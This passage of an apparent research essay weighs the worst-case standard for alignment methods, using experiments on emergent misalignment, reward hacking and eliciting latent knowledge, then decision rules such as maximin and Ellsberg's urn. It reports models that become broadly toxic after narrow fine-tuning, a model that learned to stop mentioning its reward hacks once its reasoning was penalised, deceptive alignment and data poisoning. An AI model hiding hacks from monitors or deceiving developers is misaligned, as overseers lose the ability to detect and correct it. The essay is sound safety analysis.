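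That reason is generality, which is also the reason for the cryptographer's eavesdropper. Shlegeris also gives the example of researchers who develop a form of adversarial training on the assumption that they have no tools for seeing inside a model. They expect to have some, but they want an alternative that doesn't rely on them. This is the same reasoning as in the fourth premise.

There is good reason to demand very strong safeguards around an AI that may be misaligned, because it could optimise against them. But this doesn't help us predict whether training will produce a misaligned AI.

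If most of the models that training could find are bad, failure is likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Shlegeris cites, similarly argues that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. Someone who believes this can reject a method using an ordinary estimate of probability, without a worst-case standard. Shlegeris says the right response to a sceptic here is to argue about what the distribution of models that training could find looks like.

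Marginal impact, the difference that a little extra work makes, gives the standard some support. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a logistic function of alignment progress $a$ minus the difficulty of the problem $h$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-h)}}, \qquad \frac{dP}{da} = P(1-P)$$

Extra progress helps most when $P$ is 50%, where the derivative is 0.25. At 1% or 99% the derivative is about 0.01, so the same work does roughly 1/25 as much good. Shlegeris concludes that people who think catastrophe is less than 50% likely should focus on worlds that are worse than they expect, and that people who think it more likely should focus on better ones. By this argument, Christiano should focus on worse worlds, since his figure is 20–30%, which *Returning to ARC* also gives as roughly his overall probability of an AI takeover. But the argument favours only moderately bad worlds. It implies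 that the worst ones, where almost nothing would help, deserve as little attention as the safest, whereas the worst-case standard requires success there too.

There may also be many small risks. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team labelling an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. This is a good reason not to dismiss a failure story just because it is improbable, but probability still matters, because the total depends on how likely each story is.

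The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans. It is a reason to make more pessimistic estimates, which people can do without requiring success in every world.

### Rejecting methods on paper

Another argument for the standard, which doesn't depend on how much experiments could reveal, is that working to it makes research faster. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. One failure story is enough to rule out a method, so they don't have to wait for results or predict how the method would behave in general.

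Since a method has to succeed in every world consistent with the training data, researchers can study very simple worlds, such as the Bayes net case, where it is much easier to see what goes wrong than in a real network. An experimenter who wants to know how a method will do in practice can't simplify this way, because practice is messy. Working on paper also lets researchers consider models that don't exist yet.

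Christiano and colleagues give two further advantages. If any method can pass, aiming for the harder goal greatly narrows the search. If none can, the failed attempts are still useful, because experimenters can use a clear account of where the best methods could break down to decide what to measure and watch for. That would partly answer Turner's complaint, since the breaker's story would prompt an experiment as well as rule out a proposal.

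The speed is all on the side of rejection, though, and fast rejection is only worth having if it doesn't throw out too many methods that would have worked. Suppose that judging a method on paper takes three days and testing it takes ninety, so that researchers can judge 30 methods in the time of one test. Let $r$ be the share of workable methods that they wrongly reject on paper. For every workable method found by testing, the paper search then keeps

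$$30\,(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ this is 15, a large advantage. The advantage disappears at $r = 29/30$, and at $r = 1$ the search keeps nothing, however fast it is. The calculation overstates the value of experiments because it assumes that a test today reveals whether a method will work on much more capable models.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this drawback on its home page, saying that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models" but lets it consider lots of ideas quickly. Turner's plan for the diamond may be one of those strategies. If he is right about the order in which real networks learn things, rewarding the network for approaching the diamond could work, but a breaker would still reject the plan by describing a network that learns things in a different order.

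## What experiments show about predicting the results of training

Turner and his critics disagree about how real networks learn, which researchers can study. The second premise of the argument for the worst-case standard is that nobody can know in advance how models much more capable than today's will learn. Nobody can test that premise directly, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how well people can predict the effects of training on existing models.

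### Insecure code and toxic answers

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, usually with far fewer examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic answers to general questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

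The effect did not appear when the training code was secure. It also did not appear when the code was insecure but presented as educational, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. The examples that did produce the effect were consistent with at least two kinds of model: one that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, and one that is malicious in general. The developers had no examples that distinguished the two, and training made the models somewhat more like the second.

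*Re-Emergent Misalignment* places this result in a line of research on unexpected behaviour. Researchers now understand the effect much better, at least in outline. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models with emergent misalignment, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

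The same paper measured whether fine-tuning had made a fixed misaligned answer more likely relative to an aligned one. Each of the three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of ten validation pairs. The medical model had written all the misaligned answers, so the finance and sports models had shifted towards answers from a model with different training.

Someone who knew the 2025 result could therefore have guessed in 2026 that narrow harmful data would have broad bad effects. This counts against reading the second premise as claiming that these facts are unknowable. But people learned the pattern by observing it, and developers of a much more capable model might not be able to observe a new pattern safely first.

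Reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in ways its developers didn't intend, has also had surprising effects. It has caused egregious misalignment in training environments for real products, which is closer to what the worst-case standard is about than open rudeness is.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning.

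The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and describe a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

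If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start would have become about 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80.

A model can reduce a penalty like this by hacking less or by writing about its hacks less, and a penalty based on the text doesn't distinguish between the two. A breaker could have predicted this before anyone ran the experiment, so the direction of the effect was foreseeable, unlike emergent misalignment, though it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted the size. The most pessimistic prediction would also have been wrong, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

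### Forecasting a training run

Some results of training are quite predictable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and tested how well 11 language models and a range of statistical methods could forecast them. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve, which tracks a measure such as loss or reward during training, and had to predict the curve at eight later points. The language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the code.

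The simplest forecast is that the curve will stay at its last observed value. Let $\rho$ be a forecaster's average error on a run divided by the error of this simple forecast, and let $R$ be the geometric average of $\rho$ over the runs. The skill score is then

$$S = 1 - R$$

A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no improvement on repeating the last value. On loss curves from pretraining (a model's first, general training) and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66, so its errors were about a third the size of those from repeating the last value. The best curve-fitting method, which used no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. Reward curves from reinforcement learning were harder to predict, with scores of 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

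Predicting some of the results required knowledge of how training works. In one test, language models were given two curves and two sets of settings and had to match each curve to its settings. The five strongest of nine models were right more than 80% of the time, while three did no better than chance. In another test, a code change took effect only after the observed part of the run, so the early curves did not show how the runs would differ. Two models that read a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Assuming that whichever run was ahead would stay ahead gave the right order for 46% of the pairs.

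*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how well a fine-tuned model will perform, using features of the dataset and measurements from a short trial run. It consistently beat strong alternatives on more than 1,300 runs, although all the runs started from the same model.

These are forecasts of scores, and a score often doesn't show which behaviour a model has learned. Yang and Park's city networks had nearly equal losses but generalised very differently, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown which ones would fail.

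### What the model could already do

Forecasting behaviour is harder, but it helps to look closely at the model before training starts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives a small but clear example. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and the code number for each term. They then tested it on terms that were absent from the fine-tuning data and that it had previously got wrong. The model gave the right code for 5.8% of these unseen terms.

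Before fine-tuning, the researchers had also sampled the model's answers with high randomness to see whether the right code ever appeared. Terms whose code did appear were much more likely to be among the 5.8%. Fine-tuning on other terms seems to have brought out knowledge that was already in the model but rarely showed up in its answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, such as flattery, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. If $w$ averages 1 and each response's trait stays fixed, the equation reduces to

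$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

Suppose that half of a model's responses are flattering, and that a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance between flattery and this multiplier is 0.1, so the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the developers don't reward flattery itself, if the flattering responses are better on average at whatever they do reward.

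The paper illustrates this with a simple policy, a table that lists the probability of each action. As expected, traits that correlated with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no available action displayed could not change. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research evaluates AI systems for signs of misalignment. Buck Shlegeris and the other co-authors want measurements to provide common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that currently dominate this subject. One such argument, between Turner and Demski about whether training favours reward-seekers, would be a good candidate for these measurements.

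However, selection can only act on differences that show up in training. It can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, and this method has nothing to measure if a model would deceive its developers only in a situation absent from training.

A trait that never appears in training can still grow in a neural network. This can't happen in the table, because each action has its own entry. In a network, all responses share the same parameters, so changing one kind of response can change another. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned became toxic in general conversation after training on examples of insecure code.

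### Asking for bad behaviour during training

If researchers can steer how a model generalises and say beforehand which changes will work, they can predict something about its generalisation. Inoculation prompting is an attempt to do this. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The idea is that a model that already behaves badly when told to has to change less to fit bad examples.

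*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tried this with insecure code, using a system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models did not show emergent misalignment when tested with no system prompt or with one that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a different paper whose title also begins *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a theory of why this works. Let $T(M_0, C_0)$ be how much of an unwanted trait the original model $M_0$ shows with an ordinary prompt $C_0$, and let $T(M_0, C_s)$ be how much it shows with the added instruction. If the training signal rewards a level $T^*$, then training has to make up a difference of

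$$T^* - T(M_0, C_0) \quad \text{or} \quad T^* - T(M_0, C_s)$$

depending on whether the instruction is absent or present. An instruction that already brings out the full amount of bad behaviour leaves training with nothing to add.

Developers can measure both values of $T$ without an expensive training run. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction elicited the bad behaviour before training, the less of it the model showed afterwards. Developers can therefore test many instructions before training and train only with the most promising one. This is probably the best evidence among these experiments against a sweeping version of the second premise, because the measurement predicts how a model will behave outside its training conditions.

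Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour, though. In the insecure-code experiment, a system prompt saying that the model was evil easily brought the misalignment back. Prompts saying that the model writes insecure code, or even *secure* code, brought it back to some degree. These models pass an ordinary test but misbehave in other circumstances, which is the pattern a breaker looks for. The researchers found the misbehaviour because they knew which prompts to try.

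The method also depends on finding an instruction that works on the original model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour in its emergent misalignment experiments, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests before fine-tuning. The researchers generated ten rewordings of one prompt, and the best one asked the model to play a villainous adviser. They also tested some traits that they expected to be hard to elicit with prompts, and the prompts had only a weak effect. So this kind of steering is least dependable for behaviour that the original model can't easily produce, which may include the most worrying behaviour of a more capable successor.

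### Which reporter does training find?

Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether training would produce a reporter that translates what the AI knows or one that predicts what a person would believe. Researchers can try a simplified version of this on real language models. The reporter is often a linear probe, which takes the numbers $h$ that make up the model's internal activity at some point and computes

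$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}}$$

as the probability that a statement is true. Training adjusts only $v$ and $b$, leaving the language model alone.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. Bob's errors stand in for a person's mistaken belief. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the finding that linear probes could recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. So in this setting, a trained reporter could behave like the translator.

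More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers could recover it both with methods that use only the model's outputs and with tools that examine its internal activity.

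Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three families of models that act on something they deny knowing. For example, models in one family write replies that fit a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. A second language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective technique in every setting was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it finish the sentence. This requires no access to the model's internals, so the secrets were evidently not well hidden.

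*MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry a model's knowledge, intervenes on them to check that the link is real, and then uses them to extract the knowledge. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The other 21.7% are hard to interpret because the method may have missed knowledge that was there, or the model may not have known the answer. Only missed knowledge would count as a failure under the conditions that Christiano and colleagues set, which require the model to know better than it says.

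The results are encouraging for reading knowledge out of current models, but the experiments test an easier problem than the SmartVault. In the quirky-model and secret-keeping experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and could check it, whereas the diamond's owner has to rely on a reporter when every available person would be fooled. A linear probe is also much too small to contain a model of how people think. It can only pick up what the language model has already computed, so it could behave like a human simulator only if the model represented the human's answer in a form the probe could read. The quirky models may well represent Bob's answer this way, which makes that experiment the more relevant of the two.

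These results also shouldn't change either side's mind much, because optimists and pessimists could both have expected them. Christiano and colleagues expected the human simulator to become the simpler reporter only once the AI's model of the world was very large, so they could accept that probes find the truth in the models of 2026 and still worry about later ones. A probe that kept returning Bob's errors would have been more informative, because it would have shown the feared outcome arriving early.

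### From present models to later ones

How far evidence about present models carries over depends on how likely later models are to generalise in the same way. To see this, suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a certain training method produces a human simulator. Good experimental results bring this down to 1% for present models. Let $t$ be the probability that later models resemble present ones in the relevant respect, and suppose that if they don't, the researcher is back at 30%. The probability of a human simulator in a later model is then

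$$0.01\,t + 0.3\,(1 - t)$$

With $t = 0.8$ this is 6.8%. If more experiments on the same models reduced the 1% to zero, the total would still be 6%. To reduce the total much further, researchers have to increase $t$, for example by repeating the test on models of many sizes and checking whether the result changes.

Experiments can also affect whether a failure story counts as plausible, and under the worst-case standard that judgement helps determine which worlds a method must succeed in. Google's training run makes it easier to believe that a model could learn to stop mentioning what its trainers penalise. The success of linear probes makes it harder to believe that a reporter for a *present* model will usually reproduce a person's mistakes. But a breaker can still defend a story about a later model by naming a relevant difference, such as a model of the world too large to translate simply.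 The builder can then ask at roughly what size the problem should start, and what would go wrong first as models approached that size.

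## Maximin and other decision rules for unknown probabilities

A builder and a breaker who have read the same experiments may still disagree about how likely a failure story is for a later model. Decision theory has several rules for choosing between options when the probabilities are unknown. The most cautious is maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes and so looks much like the worst-case standard. If maximin were the right rule for alignment methods, it might justify the standard even to people who think most failure stories are unlikely.

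### Ellsberg's urn

In the usual theory, a rational person maximises expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest expected score. Where there are no statistics, people use their own degrees of belief as probabilities, and others can infer these from their bets. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if it is sunny presumably thinks rain is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms acts as if they had such numerical beliefs and maximised expected utility.

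One of these axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect which bet you prefer. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described an urn that leads many people to break this rule. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays either $100 or nothing:

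| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $33 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $67 |

The last column gives the average payoff for whichever mixture of black and yellow balls is worst for the bet. Bet II, for example, is worthless if there are no black balls.

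People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. But I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV as well. No set of probabilities fits the common pattern either. Preferring I to II implies $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. Preferring IV to III implies

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$$

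which means that black is more likely than red.

The chances of winning bets I and IV are known exactly, which could explain the pattern. Ellsberg said the other two bets involve ambiguity, which depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of people's information about the probabilities, and affects their confidence in any estimate. A fair coin involves only risk, because its probabilities are known. Ellsberg expected the results of research and development to be ambiguous, along with other cases where information is scanty or opinions differ widely. Alignment methods for future AI fit his description well.

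A little evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity. In another of Ellsberg's examples, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn has exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most prefer the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. If they first draw one red and one black ball from the second urn, they are only somewhat less reluctant to use it.

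Ellsberg tried these bets informally, with imaginary money, on colleagues, many of them leading economists and decision theorists. Some kept to the axioms, but others, at one point including Savage himself, broke them and still wanted to after thinking it over. Later experiments have generally confirmed the pattern for gains, but in some experiments with losses, most people preferred the ambiguous option. Since alignment researchers are mainly worried about losses, they can't simply appeal to what people tend to do.

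Even the common preference for bets I and IV doesn't support maximin. All four bets have the same worst payoff, so a person who followed maximin would be indifferent between them, as Ellsberg pointed out. People who prefer I and IV are cautious about unknown probabilities but still take account of known ones.

### Wald, Savage and Hurwicz

Abraham Wald, a statistician, brought maximin into the general theory of statistical decisions, most fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He worked with losses and called his rule minimax. In terms of utility, if $u(M, w)$ is the score of method $M$ in world $w$, the rule is to choose the method for which

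$$\min_{w \in W} u(M, w)$$

is highest. In the invented table of three methods, A scores 100, 0 and 0 in the three worlds, B scores 90, 80 and 0, and C scores 40 in all of them. Maximin picks C, because its worst score is 40 and the others' is 0.

Savage proposed a different rule in 1951. It measures a method against the best that anyone could have done in each world. Method $M$'s regret in world $w$ is

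$$r(M, w) = \max_{M'} u(M', w) - u(M, w)$$

and the rule, minimax regret, is to choose the method whose largest regret is smallest. Sinn (1980) also credits it to a 1948 work by Niehans.

| | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Regret in world 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Method B | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Method C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret picks B. B's failure in world 3 counts as only 40 points of regret, because no available method scores more than 40 there, while C scores 60 points less than the best method in world 1.

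This rule is awkward for a field that keeps inventing methods, because adding a method that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone adds method D, which scores 0, 0 and 70. D's largest regret is 100, so the rule rejects it. But D raises the best score in world 3 to 70, which increases B's regret there from 40 to 70. C's largest regret is still 60, so the rule switches from B to C. Ellsberg notes that people who minimise regret violate the axiom that requires one complete ordering of the options.

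The economist Leonid Hurwicz published a third rule in February 1951. It takes a weighted average of a method's best and worst scores:

$$H(M) = \alpha \max_{w \in W} u(M, w) + (1 - \alpha) \min_{w \in W} u(M, w)$$

The weight $\alpha$ represents optimism, and setting it to 0 gives maximin. Method A gets $100\alpha$, B gets $90\alpha$ and C gets 40, so the rule picks C when the weight on the worst score, $1 - \alpha$, is above 0.6, and A when it is below 0.6. It never picks B, although B does almost as well as A in world 1 and 80 points better in world 2, because the rule uses only each method's best and worst scores.

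### What follows from complete ignorance

It would be natural to blame that last result on Hurwicz's formula and look for a better one. However, Hurwicz showed that any rule has the same blind spot if it satisfies a few conditions that seem reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities. A blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), gives a simplified version of his result with four conditions:

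1. Preferences are consistent, so that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
2. A method that scores at least as high as another in every world is at least as good overall, and one that scores higher in every world is better.
3. Only the scores matter, so exchanging a method's scores between worlds makes no difference.
4. If neither of two methods has different scores in two worlds, treating those worlds as one makes no difference to the choice between the methods.

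The proof compares a method that scores (90, 90, 0) in the three worlds with one that scores (0, 0, 90). Each method scores the same in the first world as in the second, so condition 4 lets us merge those worlds, which leaves (90, 0) and (0, 90). By condition 3 these are equally good, so the original methods are too. Condition 3 also lets us rearrange (0, 0, 90) as (90, 0, 0). So (90, 90, 0) is no better than (90, 0, 0), although the second method fails in one more world. B scores (90, 80, 0), which lies between them, so it must be exactly as good as both.

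This argument from ignorance supports something similar to the worst-case standard, which also treats a method that fails in one world like a method that fails in many. But alignment researchers aren't ignorant in the relevant sense. Anyone who thinks world 1 even slightly more plausible than world 3 must reject condition 3, because moving a failure from one to the other then makes a difference. Christiano treats the plausibility of failure stories as a matter of degree, so he has information that these conditions require people to ignore.

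The four conditions are also close to contradicting each other. Suppose we add a fifth, that a method is better overall if it scores at least as high in every world and higher in at least one. Then (90, 90, 0) would have to beat (90, 0, 0), which the proof rules out. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* describes the four conditions as sailing "very close to inconsistency" for this reason. A reader suggests in the comments that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way of weighting the middling cases, and so no adequate decision rule.

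Assigning probabilities even under complete ignorance is one way to avoid the problem. Sinn argues for giving each of $n$ possible states a probability of $1/n$. In the table, this gives B an expected score of 56.7, C 40 and A 33.3, so the rule picks B. But if a breaker describes three versions of world 3, there are five worlds and B's score falls to $(90 + 80)/5 = 34$, which is less than C's. Breakers can easily produce variants, as Christiano did when his story about an AI that simulates atoms turned out to be inconsistent. If every story counts equally, the choice can depend on how many versions of each one people have written.

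### A set of priors

Between complete ignorance and exact probabilities there is room for partial knowledge. In the three-colour urn, the chance of red is exactly 1/3, and the chance of black is somewhere from 0 to 2/3. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a rule on this idea. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), which they published in a journal in 1989, they replace the single prior, or starting assignment of probabilities, with a set of priors $\mathcal{C}$. The value of an option is its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set:

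$$V(M) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{w \in W} P(w)\, u(M, w)$$

The rule is to choose the option with the highest value. If utility is proportional to money, the values of the four bets are those in the last column of the urn table, so the rule recommends I over II and IV over III, which most people also prefer. Some cautious learning agents are similarly designed to plan for the worst of several models of their surroundings.

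Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Several are routine. Preferences must be complete and consistent, small enough changes in the odds must not reverse them, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. The rule's distinctive features come mostly from two other axioms.

The first is certainty-independence. If you prefer option $f$ to option $g$, you should also prefer a lottery between $f$ and a fixed prize to a lottery with the same odds between $g$ and that prize. Savage's theory supports a stronger principle, under which the common alternative could depend on the state of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict the principle to fixed prizes because an uncertain prize might make up for the weaknesses of one option but not the other.

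The other axiom, uncertainty aversion, concerns this kind of hedging. If you are indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, the bets on black and on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of $0, because there might be no balls of that colour. But if you choose between the two colours by flipping a fair coin, you remove the ambiguity, because your chance of winning is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ whatever the proportion of black balls.

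Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when the person acts as if they had a utility function and a set of priors and followed the rule. Unless the person is indifferent between everything, their choices also determine the set of priors uniquely.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the set should be, however. It can contain a single prior, in which case the rule is ordinary expected utility. It can also contain every possible prior, including certainty that the worst world is real, in which case the rule is maximin. For the three methods, suppose that the priors differ only in the probability $p$ of world 3, while worlds 1 and 2 keep their 7 to 2 ratio. B's expected score is then

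$$(1 - p)\left(\tfrac79 \times 90 + \tfrac29 \times 80\right) \approx 87.8\,(1 - p)$$

This is below C's 40 only if $p$ is more than about 0.54. So a group whose estimates for world 3 range from 1% to 50% should choose B under this rule, even though its members disagree widely and the rule uses the most pessimistic estimate.

Choosing C by maximin requires admitting priors far more pessimistic than anybody's actual opinion. Statisticians call a prior least favourable if it makes the best available expected score as low as possible. For the three methods, certainty of world 3 is such a prior, since none of them scores more than 40 there. A person who follows maximin therefore chooses as if world 3 were certain, however improbable they think it is. Wald defended his rule mildly. Gilboa and Schmeidler quote him as saying that a minimax solution seems, "in general, to be a reasonable solution"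 if the experimenter has no known prior.

Ellsberg's own proposal is less extreme. Someone who has a best estimate of the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it can weight the two considerations:

$$\rho \, E_{\text{best}}(M) + (1 - \rho) \, V(M)$$

Here $E_{\text{best}}(M)$ is the expected utility under the best estimate, and $\rho$ is the person's confidence in that estimate. If the estimate is the one in the original table and every prior is allowed, B gets $79\rho$ and C gets 40, so the rule picks B when $\rho$ is above about 0.51. According to Ellsberg, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without actually expecting the worst. This describes ordinary caution well, but someone who followed the rule could still accept a method with a known counterexample.

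### If failure costs a thousand points

Expected utility picks B only while egregious misalignment scores above −390. If it scores −1,000, the expected scores under the original probabilities are

$$A: \ 70 - 300 = -230 \qquad B: \ 63 + 16 - 100 = -21 \qquad C: \ 40$$

Expected utility now picks C, and nobody has to distrust the probabilities or dislike ambiguity to reach this answer. The other rules also become much more favourable to C:

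| Rule | Failure scores 0 | Failure scores −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | B | C |
| Maximin | C | C |
| Minimax regret | B | C |
| Hurwicz | C if the weight on the worst score is above 0.6, otherwise A | C if that weight is above about 0.055, otherwise A |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | C if some prior gives world 3 more than about 54%, otherwise B | C if some prior gives it more than about 4.4%, otherwise B |

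Ambiguity aversion still affects the choice in between. Say the best estimate for world 3 is 2%, but reasonable estimates go up to 10%. B's expected score is about 66 under the best estimate, so a developer who maximizes expected utility picks B. The score falls to −21 under the most pessimistic estimate, so a developer who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule picks C. Two developers who agree about the evidence and about how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore choose different methods.

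High stakes don't fully replace the worst-case standard, because expected utility with enormous stakes doesn't automatically favour the method that passes on paper. If world 3 has a probability of one in a million, B has the higher expected score unless failure scores below about −48 million. Some people may think human extinction is that bad compared with the benefits of a better AI. But they then have to take equally small chances of disaster from choosing C over B seriously too, such as the chance that C fails for a reason nobody has imagined, or that rejecting B leads someone else to release something worse.

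### A pass mark for proposals

Decision rules rank the options a person has, while under the worst-case standard each research proposal passes or fails, and all of them may fail. The two can be connected by scoring each method 1 in a world where it succeeds and 0 in a world where it fails. A method's worst score is then 1 if it meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't, so any method that meets the standard is a maximin choice on these scores.

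The connection is least useful when no method passes. Without C, maximin would treat A and B as equally good, because both have a worst pass-or-fail score of 0. Minimax regret would still favour B. Both fail in world 3, so neither has any regret there, but A also fails in world 2, where B succeeds. People choosing among imperfect methods need this kind of comparison.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine a related objection to maximin, that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. The mathematician John Milnor had given axioms that single out maximin, and Puppe and Schlag show that they still do if the payoffs achievable in different states overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, a person can ignore those states without violating the axioms. One such state would be a world in which AI does more damage, whatever its developers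 do, than it could in any other world. A world in which every method fails wouldn't qualify on that basis alone, because a bad enough method could fail just as badly in other worlds.

Maximin can also recommend building nothing. Suppose failure still scores −1,000 and building nothing scores 0 in every world. Without C, maximin ranks building nothing above A and B, even if world 3 has a probability of one in a billion. Expected utility also favours building nothing at the original 10%, but it favours B once world 3 is less likely than about 8%. If there were a fourth world in which even C failed, maximin would rank building nothing above C too, however improbable that world was.

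The worst-case standard avoids this outcome through its competitiveness clause, under which building nothing fails because it scores below the mark of 30. If every other method fails too, the conclusion is that researchers should keep looking, not that nobody should build AI. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. If a rival would respond by deploying A, the worst score for doing nothing is also −1,000, and maximin then ranks all the options equally.

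Much therefore depends on which worlds people admit. Under the worst-case standard, a story that is just plausible enough can eliminate a method, while a slightly less plausible one has no effect. The size of the set of priors matters in a similar way, since raising the highest estimate for world 3 from 54% to 55% changes the choice from B to C, though that effect also depends on the scores.

### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

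The best-known dispute about maximin is in political philosophy. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would follow maximin. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should instead assume an equal chance of having each place, which would lead them to favour the highest average utility. He argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions.

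If you cross a road to collect a prize, the worst that can happen is that a car kills you. If you stay at home, the worst that can happen is that you don't get the prize. A person who applied maximin would stay at home however large the prize was.

One reply is that maximin is only for unknown probabilities, and we know roughly how dangerous roads are. This is true but doesn't help much, because a traveller who has never seen a country's accident figures will still cross the road there, knowing that the risk is small without being able to put a number on it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can represent that. Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying at home 0 and death −1 million. If no admitted prior puts the chance of death above one in a million, the lowest expected value of crossing is about 99, so the traveller crosses. The absurdity comes from treating every prior as possible, which the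 traveller has no reason to do.

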